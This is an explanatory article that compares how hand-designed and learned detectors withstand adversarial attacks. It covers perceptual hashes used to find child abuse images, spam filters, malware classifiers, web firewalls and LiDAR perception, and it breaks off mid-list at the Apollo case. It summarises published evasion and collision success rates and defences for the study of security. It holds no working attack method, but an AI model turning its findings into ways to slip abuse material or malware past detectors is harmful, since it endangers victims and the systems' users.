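Online platforms check new uploads against databases of known illegal pictures, including child sexual abuse material. Resizing a picture would defeat an exact comparison of files, so platforms compare perceptual hashes, short codes that should stay nearly the same when a picture changes slightly. Engineers wrote the formulas for some of these hashes and trained networks produce others, so researchers can compare the two designs on the same task.

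If H(x) is the k-bit hash of a picture x, the normalised Hamming distance between two pictures is the share of positions at which their bits differ:

D(x, y) = (1/k) · Σ |Hᵢ(x) − Hᵢ(y)|

The system reports a match when D is no larger than a threshold τ. Two 96-bit hashes that differ in 24 places have a distance of 0.25, which is a match if τ is 0.3 but not if it is 0.2. A higher threshold catches more altered copies but also matches more unrelated pictures. Steinebach, who evaluated Microsoft's PhotoDNA hash under normal use, recommends choosing the threshold by weighing missed copies against false matches.

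### From a picture to a hash

Meta released PDQ in 2019, and *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019) describes its design. The algorithm first averages the picture over small areas. It then uses a discrete cosine transform to express the result as a sum of waves, from broad to fine, and keeps the strengths of 256 (16 × 16) of them. Each strength becomes a 1 if it is above the median and a 0 otherwise. PDQ also gives a quality score that identifies pictures too uniform to be useful.

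PhotoDNA dates from 2009, and more than 70 companies use it, according to *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2024). It relies on hand-written image transforms, but Microsoft has kept the details secret and requires users to sign non-disclosure agreements. The output format is public and consists of 144 numbers of 8 bits each, or 1,152 bits.

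The main step of Apple's NeuralHash is a trained network. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues extracted NeuralHash from a Mac and described its steps in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2022). NeuralHash shrinks the picture to 360 by 360 pixels and passes it to the network, which has 1.8 million trained parameters and produces 128 numbers. Apple trained the network to give similar numbers for two versions of one picture and dissimilar numbers for different pictures. A fixed matrix then combines the 128 numbers into 96, and each of these becomes a 1 or a 0 depending on its sign.

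NeuralHash uses learned features followed by a fixed projection and matching rule, while PDQ uses only hand-designed features. Both convert continuous numbers into bits that change abruptly, so the earlier bound for composed functions gives no guarantee for either hash.

### Evasion and forced collision

In an evasion attack, someone alters a known picture until its hash no longer matches the one in the database. In a forced collision, someone alters a harmless picture until its hash matches a chosen hash from the database. Evasion is usually easier because the hash can move in any direction, whereas in a forced collision it must end up close to the chosen hash.

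Evasion lets illegal material through, while collisions can incriminate innocent people or flood human reviewers with false alarms. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CertPHash*, add that if a platform keeps a list of approved hashes, an attacker can make an illegal picture's hash collide with one of them.

Some collisions occur between unaltered pictures. With an ideal 96-bit hash, someone would have to hash about 2⁴⁸ (281 trillion) pictures before expecting two to share a code. *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) reports several NeuralHash collisions after hashing only about 2¹⁶ (65,536) pictures of human faces. The search required no knowledge of NeuralHash's design. NeuralHash's codes for faces evidently vary much less than their 96-bit length would allow. PhotoDNA, which has no learned part, produced near-collisions after roughly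 25,000 to 131,000 evaluations, depending on the threshold.

### One test of all three hashes

Madden and colleagues ran the same black-box attacks on PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash. Each query gave the attacker the hash of one image. For each of 100 ImageNet photographs, the attacker had up to 3,000 queries to change the hash and 2,000 more to reduce the visible damage to the image.

An attack counted only if its distortion, normalised per pixel, stayed below 0.1. If this measure is the root-mean-square change in brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, the limit is about 25 of 255 levels. A change of that size is visible, but it is smaller than the distortions of 0.19 to 0.42 in some of the earlier attacks that Madden and colleagues criticised.

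To count as an evasion, an attack also had to move the hash by at least 0.3, because most pairs of distinct pictures are further apart than that. The strongest attack succeeded on 92 per cent of pictures for PhotoDNA, 28 per cent for NeuralHash and 1 per cent for PDQ. A forced collision had to bring the new hash within 0.1 of the chosen one, and every attempt failed on all three hashes.

The distortion limit accounts for part of PDQ's lead. On one sample picture, moving the hash by 0.3 took a distortion of 0.05 for PhotoDNA, 0.07 for NeuralHash and 0.14 for PDQ. With a limit of 0.15, the attack on PDQ would have succeeded for that picture. PDQ probably needed more distortion because of its averaging and its use of broad waves, which largely cancel scattered pixel changes before they reach the bits.

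### How the threshold changes the ranking

Madden and colleagues also report results for other required distances. The table gives the highest success rate that any of their evasion attacks achieved.

| Distance the hash had to move | PhotoDNA | NeuralHash | PDQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 99% | 64% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 77% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 92% | 28% | 1% |
| 0.4 | 1% | 0% | 0% |

All three hashes look weak at a threshold of 0.1 and almost perfectly safe at 0.4. Neither row is a fair comparison, because the same distance means something different for each hash. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022) reports that PDQ wrongly matches 1 per cent of unrelated pictures at a threshold of 0.325, while NeuralHash does so at 0.1. At those thresholds, Madden's results would put evasion at about 99 per cent for NeuralHash and no more than 1 per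 cent for PDQ. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different pictures and possibly different versions of NeuralHash, but a single threshold of 0.3 clearly makes the learned hash look harder to evade than it is.

Madden and colleagues counted how many of PhotoDNA's 1,152 bits changed, but Yang and colleagues describe the usual matching rule as a limit of 1,800 on the sum of the differences between two hashes' 144 numbers. These measures can give very different results. A number that rises from 127 to 128 changes by 1, yet all eight of its bits flip. If an attack adds 3 to every number, the differences add up to 432, less than a quarter of the limit, so the picture still matches. But if the numbers are spread evenly from 0 to 255, about 37 per cent of the bits flip, which Madden's test would count as a successful evasion. Some of the 92 per cent may therefore still match under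 the rule that platforms use.

### How the query limit changes the ranking

Madden and colleagues list an earlier black-box attack with a 73 per cent success rate against PDQ, at the same distortion limit and the same required distance of 0.3. That attack used up to 8 million queries per picture, 1,600 times as many as theirs. PDQ's large lead in the ranking therefore holds against an attacker with a few thousand queries, but may disappear against one who can make millions.

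Forced collisions also appear more achievable with more queries. Madden and colleagues cite earlier attacks that succeeded 83 per cent of the time against PhotoDNA with 2 million queries and 100 per cent of the time against PDQ with 600,000. Those attacks distorted the pictures more, and the new hash only had to come within 0.3 of its target. A threshold that loose can also count pictures that were not successfully attacked. In Madden and colleagues' own experiments, 43 per cent of NeuralHash pictures "collided" at a threshold of 0.4, which they attribute to unrelated pictures already having similar hashes.

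Which query limit is realistic depends on where the hash runs. A platform that computes hashes on its own servers can restrict how often each user tries. If the software runs on the user's device, as Apple proposed in 2021, an attacker can query a copy of it without anyone noticing. Madden and colleagues chose their limit partly because the hashing programs were slow, so it is weak evidence of how many queries a determined attacker could make. *Deep perceptual hashing is not robust*, by the Imperial College London team that reported the 73 per cent result, concludes that existing algorithms do not withstand even black-box evasion.

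### When the attacker knows the design

A black-box attacker sees only the bits of the hash. Most tiny changes to a picture don't change the hash, and larger ones flip bits erratically, so the attacker struggles to tell which changes are helping. A white-box attacker can instead calculate gradients from the numbers that are converted into those bits.

Struppek and colleagues used this access to try to force NeuralHash collisions on 10,000 ImageNet pictures. They built a substitute database from 20,580 photographs of dogs and altered each picture to match the dog hash closest to its own. All 96 bits matched for 90.81 per cent of the pictures. Matching one particular hash, rather than the closest of many, would be harder. The altered pictures had an average structural similarity of 0.96 to the originals, where 1 means identical, though some showed noticeable patches of colour.

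Hand-designed hashes are no safer than learned ones once their design is known. In *Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions*, Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer, then at Facebook AI, produced exact white-box collisions for nearly every image pair and every type of hash they tested, including hashes with no learned part, since a cosine transform has gradients just as a network does.

PhotoDNA's secrecy postponed this problem for 17 years. In March 2026, Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel released *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*, which studies a reconstruction they call "Alleged PhotoDNA". The security news site CyberInsider reports that the reconstruction gives the same hashes as the original across large datasets, and that Microsoft confirmed at least some of the attacks affect the deployed version. This is better evidence of weakness in PhotoDNA than Madden's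 92 per cent, because it does not depend on how Madden's team counted bits.

### A defence for learned hashes

In August 2026, Sun, Kim and colleagues published *Double Down on Defense*, which presents a way to protect existing learned hashes without retraining them. They tested it on eight learned hashes, including NeuralHash, C-PDQ and C-PDNA. The last two are neural networks that Yang and colleagues trained to reproduce the outputs of PDQ and PhotoDNA, with extra training to limit how much an attack can change the hash. The study has no results for PDQ or PhotoDNA themselves.

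The first part of the defence, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to both pictures in a pair, compares their hashes, repeats this many times and takes the majority decision. The second part, hardening, slightly alters a reference picture before its owner publishes it, so that later copies match more reliably. Sun and colleagues matched pictures at a threshold of 0.2 and averaged the results over three distortion budgets.

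| Version | White-box evasion | Black-box evasion | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original hashes | 98.6% | 20.6% | None for six of the eight |
| With smoothing | 43.8% | 18.0% | 0.252 |
| With smoothing and hardening | 11.8% | 1.3% | 0.299 |

Without the defence, the white-box attack succeeded 100 per cent of the time against *DINOHash*, whose developers used adversarial training. The black-box attacker had only 1,500 queries per picture, so an attacker with more queries might succeed far more often than 1.3 per cent of the time. At the middle distortion budget, which is close to Madden's limit, Sun's black-box attack evaded the undefended NeuralHash 28 per cent of the time. Madden's strongest attack, with up to 5,000 queries, evaded it 77 per cent of the time at the same threshold.

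Results also varied widely between budgets, which the averages don't show. At the largest budget, the white-box attack still evaded the defended NeuralHash in 60 per cent of cases and another hash, SimDINO, in 98.3 per cent. Those attacks severely degraded the pictures, but this matters less to someone who only needs the content to remain recognisable. Sun and colleagues assume a white-box attacker who knows about the defence, but they don't mention averaging over the random noise, a standard way to adapt an attack to a randomised defence. A better-adapted attack might succeed more often at every budget.

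Hardening provides most of the protection against black-box attacks, but it works only if the attacker starts from the hardened picture. A photographer can harden a picture before publishing it, but a platform cannot harden abuse images that are already in circulation. The platform can use only smoothing, which on its own reduced black-box evasion by less than three points.

Hardening also has side effects. It visibly changed many pictures; for DINOHash, the average structural similarity to the original was 0.70. The hardened version of one hash, SSCD, missed 23.6 per cent of copies after mild ordinary edits, compared with 0.5 per cent before hardening.

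### What the certified radius guarantees

Smoothing also provides a mathematical guarantee. Let p be a cautious estimate of the share of noisy comparisons that report a match, and let σ be the strength of the noise. If an attacker changes the uploaded picture by δ, the share of matches stays at or above

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve, Φ⁻¹ is its inverse and ‖δ‖ is the Euclidean length of the change. The majority decision remains a match as long as this value is above one half, which is true for every change shorter than the certified radius:

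R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.1 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.128. The guarantee covers any attack within that distance, including attacks not yet invented. Because p is estimated from a finite sample, the guarantee holds with 99.9 per cent confidence rather than certainty.

Sun and colleagues report radii of about 0.3 for all eight hashes, but this mostly reflects their sampling. They estimated p from 5,000 noisy comparisons. Even if all 5,000 agree, the cautious estimate of p is only 0.9986, which limits the radius to 0.2993. Seven of the eight hashes average exactly this maximum, and NeuralHash averages 0.2987, so the test cannot show which hash is more robust.

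A radius of 0.3 is also very small. The pictures have 512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 colour values, each from 0 to 1. An attacker who changes values by a single brightness level out of 255 can alter about 5,850 of them, fewer than 1 per cent, before leaving the guaranteed region. The smallest budget in the attack tests was 40, 133 times the radius. Low success rates at that distance are useful evidence, but they cover only the attacks tested and don't guarantee robustness to others.

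The certificate does not cover cropping or rotation unless the total change in pixel values is that small. It also does not cover forced collisions, and a hash can receive a perfect certificate by matching everything. C-PDQ matched all the unrelated pairs that Sun and colleagues sampled, with or without the defence, and still received the full radius of 0.2993. Its 0 per cent evasion rate under the defence is therefore not evidence that it is a useful filter. Yang and colleagues had trained C-PDQ to imitate PDQ using small pictures of handwritten digits, which may explain why it could not tell photographs apart.

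### Whether more hand-design means less vulnerability

In Madden's test, the two hand-designed hashes were the most and least vulnerable, with the learned one between them, so vulnerability did not follow the degree of hand-design. If the bit count exaggerated PhotoDNA's weakness, NeuralHash might be the most vulnerable of the three, but two hand-designed hashes and one learned hash would still be too few to establish a pattern. The three also differ in length, in distance measure and in how much they average the picture.

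PDQ resists attack better than NeuralHash when the attacker can make only a few queries, and the gap widens when both are set to the same false-positive rate. This is stronger evidence for PDQ's particular features than for hand-design in general. Neither hand-designed nor learned hashes have shown much resistance to an attacker with full knowledge of the system unless a special defence is added.

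Training can also make one learned hash much more vulnerable than another. Yang and colleagues trained one network to imitate PhotoDNA and another to imitate it while limiting the effect of attacks. The same white-box evasion attack succeeded on 89 per cent of pictures for the first network and 1 per cent for the second. That protection has limits, since Sun's white-box attack evaded the undefended C-PDNA in 83 per cent of cases even at the smallest budget, though with different pictures and a different matching threshold. Even so, both of Yang's networks were fully learned and imitated the same hand-designed hash, so the gap between them must come from their training.

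## Spam, malware and web filters built on engineered features

In most security filters, engineers choose what to measure in an email, a program or a web request, and training sets how much each measurement counts. In a perceptual hash, by contrast, people write the matching rule and sometimes leave the features to training. Spammers and malware writers have a financial reason to beat security filters, so researchers began early to study the weaknesses of combining engineered features with learned weights.

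### How innocuous words lower a spam score

A simple spam filter uses the same kind of weighted sum as a linear image classifier, with rules in place of pixels. If φⱼ(x) is 1 when rule j matches message x and 0 otherwise, and wⱼ is the rule's weight, the score is

s(x) = Σ wⱼ · φⱼ(x)

and the filter blocks the message when s(x) is above a threshold τ. Take an invented example in which τ is 5. A fraudulent message demands urgent payment (weight 2.5), contains a link whose visible text differs from its real address (3.0) and comes from a domain that is only days old (1.5). It scores 7.0, so the filter blocks it.

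An expert who set these weights by hand would probably make them all positive, because each rule describes something suspicious. Training can also produce negative weights, because some words are more common in legitimate mail. Suppose "agenda", "minutes" and a few dozen other office words each get a weight of −0.5. If the sender adds five of them, the score falls to 4.5 and the message gets through, although the fraud is unchanged. The sender needs more than (s − τ)/|w| such words, which is four here. Image attacks usually have a perturbation budget, but an email can be almost any length, so even a message that scored 50 would need only 91 different office words to get through.

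The negative weights help legitimate email get through. A genuine invoice from a new supplier might match the same three rules, and ordinary office words would lower its score to 4.5 too. If the engineers removed the negative weights, the filter would block both the fraudulent email and the invoice.

Evtimov and colleagues cite Dalvi and colleagues (2004) and Lowd and Meek (2005) as early work on attacks against learned models. Dalvi and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game in which the sender adapts to the filter. Lowd and Meek showed that senders could evade filters by adding a few "good words" (recounted in Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, *More Is Never Less*, 2026).

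Replacing the weighted sum with a neural network does not remove the weakness. Herzog and colleagues point out that when the inputs record only which features are present, the first layer of a standard network still adds together the lists of learned numbers for those features. Harmless features can therefore cancel suspicious ones before the later layers process the result. They describe several such attacks on real detectors. Šrndić and Laskov inserted content into malicious PDF files, which lowered the scores the PDFRATE detector gave them from nearly 100 per cent to a median of about 33 per cent. Liang and colleagues evaded the phishing-page classifier that Chrome used at the time by adding features typical of harmless pages.

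### Malware detectors with engineered and learned features

EMBER, a public dataset and feature format released in 2018, is the standard research example of a malware detector with engineered features. Hand-written code turns a Windows program into a fixed list of measurements, such as its size, the library functions it uses, how random each section of the file looks and how often each byte value occurs. Training then fits boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The version in *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) uses 2,568 measurements and detected 94.48 per cent of the malware in the test set while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the harmless files.

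MalConv is a convolutional neural network that learns its own features from a file's raw bytes instead of using a list of hand-designed measurements.

Kozák and Jureček (2025), in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, attacked both designs with the black-box tool MAB-Malware. It tries changes that should leave a program working, learns which kinds succeed and stops when the detector no longer flags the file. It fooled the boosted trees with 74.77 per cent of 6,614 altered malware files and MalConv with 90.99 per cent of 5,397. Song and colleagues reported a similar gap when they introduced the tool, with rates of 74.4 per cent for the boosted trees and 97.7 per cent for MalConv.

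These results favour engineered features, but an earlier experiment by Kozák and co-authors gave the opposite ranking. They used a similar set of changes with a different learning algorithm, and fooled the trees 68.64 per cent of the time and MalConv only 13.32 per cent. The low figure for MalConv is more likely due to a poor search than to a robust detector, because another search through similar changes fooled it nine times in ten. The two detectors' thresholds also affect the ranking, since a detector with a higher threshold for flagging files is easier to evade.

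The highest success rate against each detector is therefore more informative. Kozák and Jureček cite a white-box attack by Kreuk and colleagues that misled MalConv in 99 per cent of cases by adding up to 1,000 bytes to unused parts of the file. The boosted trees have been almost as easy to evade. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026), Košťál and Jureček ran five attack tools in six configurations and kept the best result for each file. Of the malware that the 2018 EMBER classifier had detected, 98.35 per cent of the files in one collection and 92.20 per cent in another passed as harmless after the attacks. An attacker with only one tool would succeed less often, but many attackers could run several.

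EMBER2024 also combines engineered features with boosted trees, but it was much harder to evade. As with the learned hashes, two systems of the same general design can differ greatly in vulnerability. Košťál and Jureček do not give a comparable success rate for the tools they used against EMBER2024, but they describe it as relatively low. EMBER2024 also detected 97.6 per cent of the unaltered malware in the first collection, while the 2018 classifier detected only 42.1 per cent. Joyce and colleagues had trained it on newer files and added measurements, so the gap between the two EMBER versions could come from either change.

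Joyce and colleagues also assembled 6,315 malicious files that none of the roughly 70 antivirus products on VirusTotal, a file-scanning service, had detected at first. They mixed these with harmless files and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when a detector ranks every malicious file above every harmless one. EMBER2024 scored 0.57, compared with 0.997 on the ordinary test set. Part of this drop occurred because malware made up half of the ordinary test set but only about 2 per cent of the new mixture, and the measure falls when malware is rarer. But the classifier scored 0.90 in another test, where new malware families made up less than 1 per cent of the files, so the evasive files must also be harder to detect. Nobody had designed them against EMBER2024, so whatever hid them from commercial products also partly hid them from a different detector.

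### Changing a feature vector and changing a file

Researchers can attack an engineered malware detector in feature space by directly editing the list of measurements taken from a file. If φ is the code that measures a file z, the attack finds a list x′ that the detector classifies as harmless. To use that result, a criminal must change z into a file z′ that still runs, does its damage and satisfies φ(z′) = x′, and no such file may exist.

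Attacks are difficult because changing one measurement can change others. Adding a single library function, for example, can also change the function count, the file size and the frequency of every byte value. Kozák and Jureček describe an attack by Hu and colleagues that reached 98 to 100 per cent success by editing lists of the functions that programs call. Hu's team gave no method for turning the edited lists back into programs, so the result does not show that anyone could build such malware. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022) accepts gradient attacks on handcrafted features, provided the attacker can make the same changes in practice.

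Pierazzi and colleagues, whose framework Herzog's team uses, set four conditions for a realistic attack. The attacker must use only available transformations and preserve what the program does. The result must look plausible and survive any cleaning the defender applies before measuring the file. Pierazzi's team met these conditions for Android malware by transplanting working code from harmless apps.

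Even results from attacks on real files can overstate the danger. Košťál and Jureček did not check whether their altered programs still worked. The tools they used are meant to preserve function, but the researchers acknowledge that some output can be faulty. The share of files that both evaded EMBER and still worked may therefore be lower than 98 and 92 per cent. The attacks can also make files noticeably larger. One tool increased the average size of the files in the second collection by more than 1,000 per cent.

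An engineered feature helps the defender more when it is harder for the attacker to change. Malware that steals data over a network needs code to reach the network, so removing all of that code would stop it from stealing data. But many names and dates inside a Windows program file have no effect on how the program runs, so an attacker can easily change them.

The formula used to calculate a feature also affects how easily an attacker can manipulate it. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) gives the example of byte proportions. If one byte value makes up 20 per cent of a file, doubling the file's size with other bytes reduces that share to 10 per cent without changing the malicious code. If the feature were the number of such bytes instead of their share, adding bytes could never lower it.

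Learned features can also depend on things that an attacker can freely change. Demetrio and colleagues found that MalConv had learned to rely partly on the MS-DOS header, a block at the start of every Windows program that is there mainly for compatibility with old systems. When Kozák and Jureček repeated an attack that alters only part of this header, it fooled MalConv with 93.05 per cent of the files. Engineers can choose such features too. The EMBER2024 team added every entry in the header to its measurements, even though an engineer would know that most of the header does nothing. These entries may well help to detect malware whose writers have not thought about them, but they offer little protection against those who have.

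### Web firewalls with learned weights

A web application firewall inspects requests to a website and blocks those that look like attacks. Many products use the Core Rule Set, a collection of hand-written text patterns maintained by the security foundation OWASP. Experts give each rule a severity from 2 to 5, and the firewall blocks a request if the total severity of the matching rules exceeds a threshold. The operator can also choose one of four strictness levels, and each higher level switches on more rules.

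*ModSec-Learn* (2024) introduced a version of this firewall that keeps the rules but learns their weights from examples. In *ModSec-AdvLearn* (2023), Floris, Scano and colleagues tested how well such a firewall withstands SQL injection, using the 62 rules written for these attacks. The search program WAF-A-MoLE rewrote each attack without changing its effect, sending up to 2,000 queries and keeping the variants that lowered the firewall's suspicion score. The table gives detection rates on one dataset, with all 62 rules active and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

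| How the firewall combines the rules | Original attacks detected | Rewritten attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Severities set by experts | 61.0% | 39.1% |
| Trained linear model | 86.8% | 64.0% |
| Trained random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 87.0% | 64.3% |
| Linear model after adversarial training | 85.3% | 82.6% |
| Random forest after adversarial training | 87.2% | 84.9% |

The version with the most hand-design was the most vulnerable. Every row used the same rules, so the improvement came entirely from learning how to combine them. This is evidence against the idea that learning exposes a filter to input attacks. The comparison is fair because the team ran the search separately against each version.

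Floris and colleagues describe the result as an 85 per cent improvement in robustness. This is relative to the best expert configuration, which used fewer rules and detected 45.9 per cent of the rewritten attacks. The gain is 39 percentage points.

Floris and colleagues also examined where the linear model's improvement came from. The search program had avoided more than a third of the rules, and ordinary training had put most of the model's positive weight on those rules. Adversarial training shifted weight to rules that the program could not avoid and to rules that its rewriting triggered by accident. The second group offers less dependable protection, because a different program might not trigger those rules. The researchers used WAF-A-MoLE for both training and testing, so 84.9 per cent may be too optimistic for an attacker with other methods. They acknowledge that new attacks against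 the retrained model can still succeed.

They also tried a defence that requires no examples of rewritten attacks. Suppose an attacker can switch at most λ rules on or off. The score of a linear model then changes by at most λ times its largest weight, so training can limit the damage by keeping that weight small:

minimise Σ loss + λ · max|wⱼ|

Suppose an attack matches three rules and the threshold is 4. If the rules have weights of 5, 1 and 1, avoiding the first reduces the score from 7 to 2, and the attack gets through. If each rule has a weight of 2.33, avoiding one leaves the score at about 4.7, which still blocks the attack. On a second dataset, this defence detected 98.3 per cent of the rewritten attacks. On the first dataset, with all the rules active, it detected only 58.7 per cent, fewer than the ordinary linear model did. The difference may arise because the defence assumes that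 an attacker can switch rules on and off independently, which is not possible when rewriting a real attack.

### Classifiers that added content cannot reassure

A monotonic classifier never becomes less suspicious when a measurement increases. To stop an attacker from hiding malware under harmless content, the measurements themselves must also never fall when the attacker adds something. Let z′ be the file z with extra content. If φ(z′) is at least as large as φ(z) in every position, and f is monotonic, then

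f(φ(z′)) ≥ f(φ(z))

so a file that was above the threshold stays above it. This holds even if the attacker knows every detail of the detector. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* goes further and shows that, once its features have been suitably transformed, any robust classifier can be read as a monotonic one.

A weighted sum is monotonic if none of its weights is negative. In the spam example, setting the negative weights to zero would keep the fraudulent message at 7.0 no matter how many office words the sender added, but it would also leave the genuine invoice at 7.0. The engineers could raise the threshold to let the invoice through, but that would also let through more spam. Herzog and colleagues report that Incer and colleagues' monotonic malware detector lost about 13 per cent in detection rate, which Incer's team regarded as a trade-off for security.

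The expert-weighted firewall shows why the condition on measurements matters. Its severities are all positive, so an extra matching rule can only raise the score. But a small addition to a request can break up the text that a rule looks for, so the rule no longer matches. The search program could still push detection down to 39 per cent because the measurements were not monotonic, even though the classifier was.

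MalSets, the Android malware detector that Herzog's team proposes, avoids much of the usual loss in accuracy. It converts each feature of an app, such as a requested permission, into a list of numbers. For each position in the list, it keeps only the largest value from any feature. If one feature scores 0.9 for something suspicious and the attacker adds 999 harmless features that score 0, the maximum is still 0.9, whereas an average would fall to 0.0009. A monotonic classifier then makes the decision. MalSets can also process features that did not exist when it was trained, which matters because 85 per cent of the distinct features in the team's test period never appeared in the training year.

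None of the five families of attack in the team's tests evaded MalSets, and it had the best balance of missed malware and false alarms under attack. However, the attackers in these tests could only add content, and Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that criminals can also remove or disguise parts of an app. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) shows why this matters, because its monotonic classifiers gave stronger guarantees against insertions than the alternatives, but models trained to withstand both insertions and deletions held up better against an unrestricted attacker.

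### What real attackers do

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) uses three case studies to argue that criminals beat machine-learning systems with simple tactics, and that security practitioners have therefore not prioritised defences against sophisticated attacks. The supporting material listed on its companion site includes screenshots of 100 phishing pages that evaded detection and the entries to a 2021 contest in evading phishing detectors. Evtimov and colleagues also consider unsophisticated attacks more likely than mathematically optimised ones, and just as hard to defend against. Raff and colleagues cite a survey of 28 companies in which only six were ready to assign staff to building robust models.

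Network intrusion detection seems to fit the same pattern. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) notes that outsiders cannot see a deployed detector's gradients and that its designers do not intend outsiders to query it. The paper also reports no concrete evidence that a real intruder has ever used gradients to avoid detection. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) makes the same point, but both papers cite Apruzzese and co-authors for it, so they do little to confirm it independently. The lack of evidence also means less than it might seem to, because a defender who finds a file that slipped past a detector usually can't tell whether its author calculated the changes or guessed them.

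Random changes to malware can evade commercial products more often than changes chosen by a trained attack tool. Košťál and Jureček describe an early tool whose trained version did about two percentage points better than random changes against the classifier it had trained on, but worse against the products on VirusTotal. In one collection, the median number of products that detected the malware fell from 54 out of 65 to 26 after the trained version's changes, and to 16 after random changes. The trained version of another tool, AMG, evaded EMBER 53.84 per cent of the time but commercial products only 2.31 per cent of the time on average. Random changes evaded the commercial products 11.65 per cent of the time. Both tools had apparently learned quirks of one detector that were of little use against others.

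Laboratory rankings are a poor guide to which detector will best resist attacks in use. White-box tests favour boosted trees over neural networks partly because an attacker can compute gradients through a network but not through a tree. That difference doesn't help an attacker who makes random changes and keeps those that work. Such an attacker's success depends more on how many tries the system allows, whether it reveals a score or only a verdict, and whether the easiest changes affect the most heavily weighted features. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) comes closer to this case by considering an attacker who picks candidates at random and keeps the best, instead of following the gradient.

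Results against commercial products also disagree. MalwareTotal, one of the tools that Košťál and Jureček used, evaded two commercial products 92.63 and 98.52 per cent of the time in its developers' tests. Košťál and Jureček found that most of the ten leading products they checked resisted their attacks fairly well. However, they had replaced one of MalwareTotal's components and selected files mainly for their success against EMBER, so their attacks were probably weaker than attacks aimed at a particular product. The products on VirusTotal may also have different settings from those on customers' computers.

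Criminals may not keep using simple methods. Much of the evidence about their habits dates from 2022 or earlier, and those habits depend on how much work the alternatives take. Most of the tools in the 2026 study are public, although Košťál and Jureček had to fix bugs and outdated software before they could run them on a large scale. A well-funded group could make such repairs without much difficulty, and they would be unnecessary if someone released a working version.

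## When a mixed system inherits the weakness of its learned part

Fooling a malware classifier helps a criminal only if the rest of the security system acts on the classifier's mistake. The same applies to a driverless car's object detector or a face-recognition network, because hand-written code often controls what the network receives and how its output is used. An attack on the learned part becomes an attack on the whole system when four conditions hold.

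### The four premises

Let h be a hand-designed component, m a learned one and r the rule that combines their outputs. (In the earlier formula g(h(x)), h was the learned part.) For an input x, the system's output is

S(x) = r(h(x), m(x))

An attacker who replaces x with an altered input makes S err if:

1. the change stays within the budget and misleads m;
2. the change reaches m after any preprocessing;
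3. r acts on m's error;
4. h does not reveal the change.

Suppose a car brakes when a network reports an obstacle, unless a radar check finds the road clear. A phantom obstacle that fools the network stops the car only if the radar check fails to rule it out. Premises 3 and 4 are linked, because h matters only through r. If the radar check only logged a warning, the car would brake even when the radar found the road clear.

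Anyone who claims that a mixed system is safe from attacks on its learned part should therefore be able to say which premise is false for that system, and any of the premises can be.

The main objection to premise 1 is that attackers in the laboratory control the input more precisely than real attackers can. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) tested nine LiDARs and found that an attacker could make only one, the old Velodyne VLP-16, record a chosen pattern of false points. Attacks that need an exact pattern therefore fail against the other eight. Premise 1 is also provably false for the smoothed perceptual hashes, but only for input changes within their tiny certified radius.

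Premise 2 fails when the code that runs before the network discards the attacker's change to the input. Baidu's driving system Apollo uses a map to remove laser points that lie outside the road, so a phantom object on the pavement never reaches its network. An attacker who knows about the filter can put the phantom in the lane instead.

The objection to premise 3 is that a wrong output does not always cause a wrong action. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, explains that hiding an object from a LiDAR could lead to a collision only if the LiDAR dominates the combination of sensors and the attack lasts while the car approaches the object. If the combining rule gives priority to a radar that still detects the object, premise 3 fails. It also fails for openpilot when the driver has not turned on cruise control, because the safety device then blocks the network's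 commands.

Premise 4 is often the easiest for a defender to undermine, because a learned model may not use evidence that a simple rule can check. For example, a phantom car does not block the laser beams that a solid car would. Checking for this defeated most attacks in the 2020 study of LiDAR detectors.

### How two checks combine

Suppose attackers evade one check in 30 per cent of attempts and another in 90 per cent. If either check can block the input, an attack must evade both:

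0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27

So 27 per cent of attacks get through. If both checks must agree before the system blocks anything, an attack gets through unless both catch it:

1 − (0.70 × 0.10) = 0.93

That is 93 per cent, which is worse than using either check alone. Designers may still require both checks to agree because this reduces false alarms. If one check wrongly flags 2 per cent of ordinary inputs and the other 5 per cent, and their errors are independent, requiring agreement cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent. Blocking an input when either check flags it raises the rate to 6.9 per cent.

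Multiplying the rates assumes the checks are independent, meaning an attack that evades one is no more or less likely than any other to evade the second. If either check can block an attack alone, 30 per cent of attacks get through when every attack that evades the stronger check also evades the weaker one, and 20 per cent get through when as few attacks as possible evade both. If both checks must agree to block an attack, 90 to 100 per cent get through.

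These ranges hold only while the individual rates stay at 30 and 90 per cent, and an adaptive attacker can raise those rates by searching for one input that evades both checks. If such inputs are easy to find, nearly every attack can succeed, even in a system where either check can block an input. An attacker can also try repeatedly. Ten independent attempts, each with a 27 per cent chance of success, give about a 96 per cent chance that at least one succeeds.

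Two checks that use the same sensor are especially unlikely to be independent, because one false signal reaches both.

### The 2019 attack on Apollo

Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, studied Apollo, which is open source. Its LiDAR detector worked as follows:

1. Hand-written code removed points outside the road.
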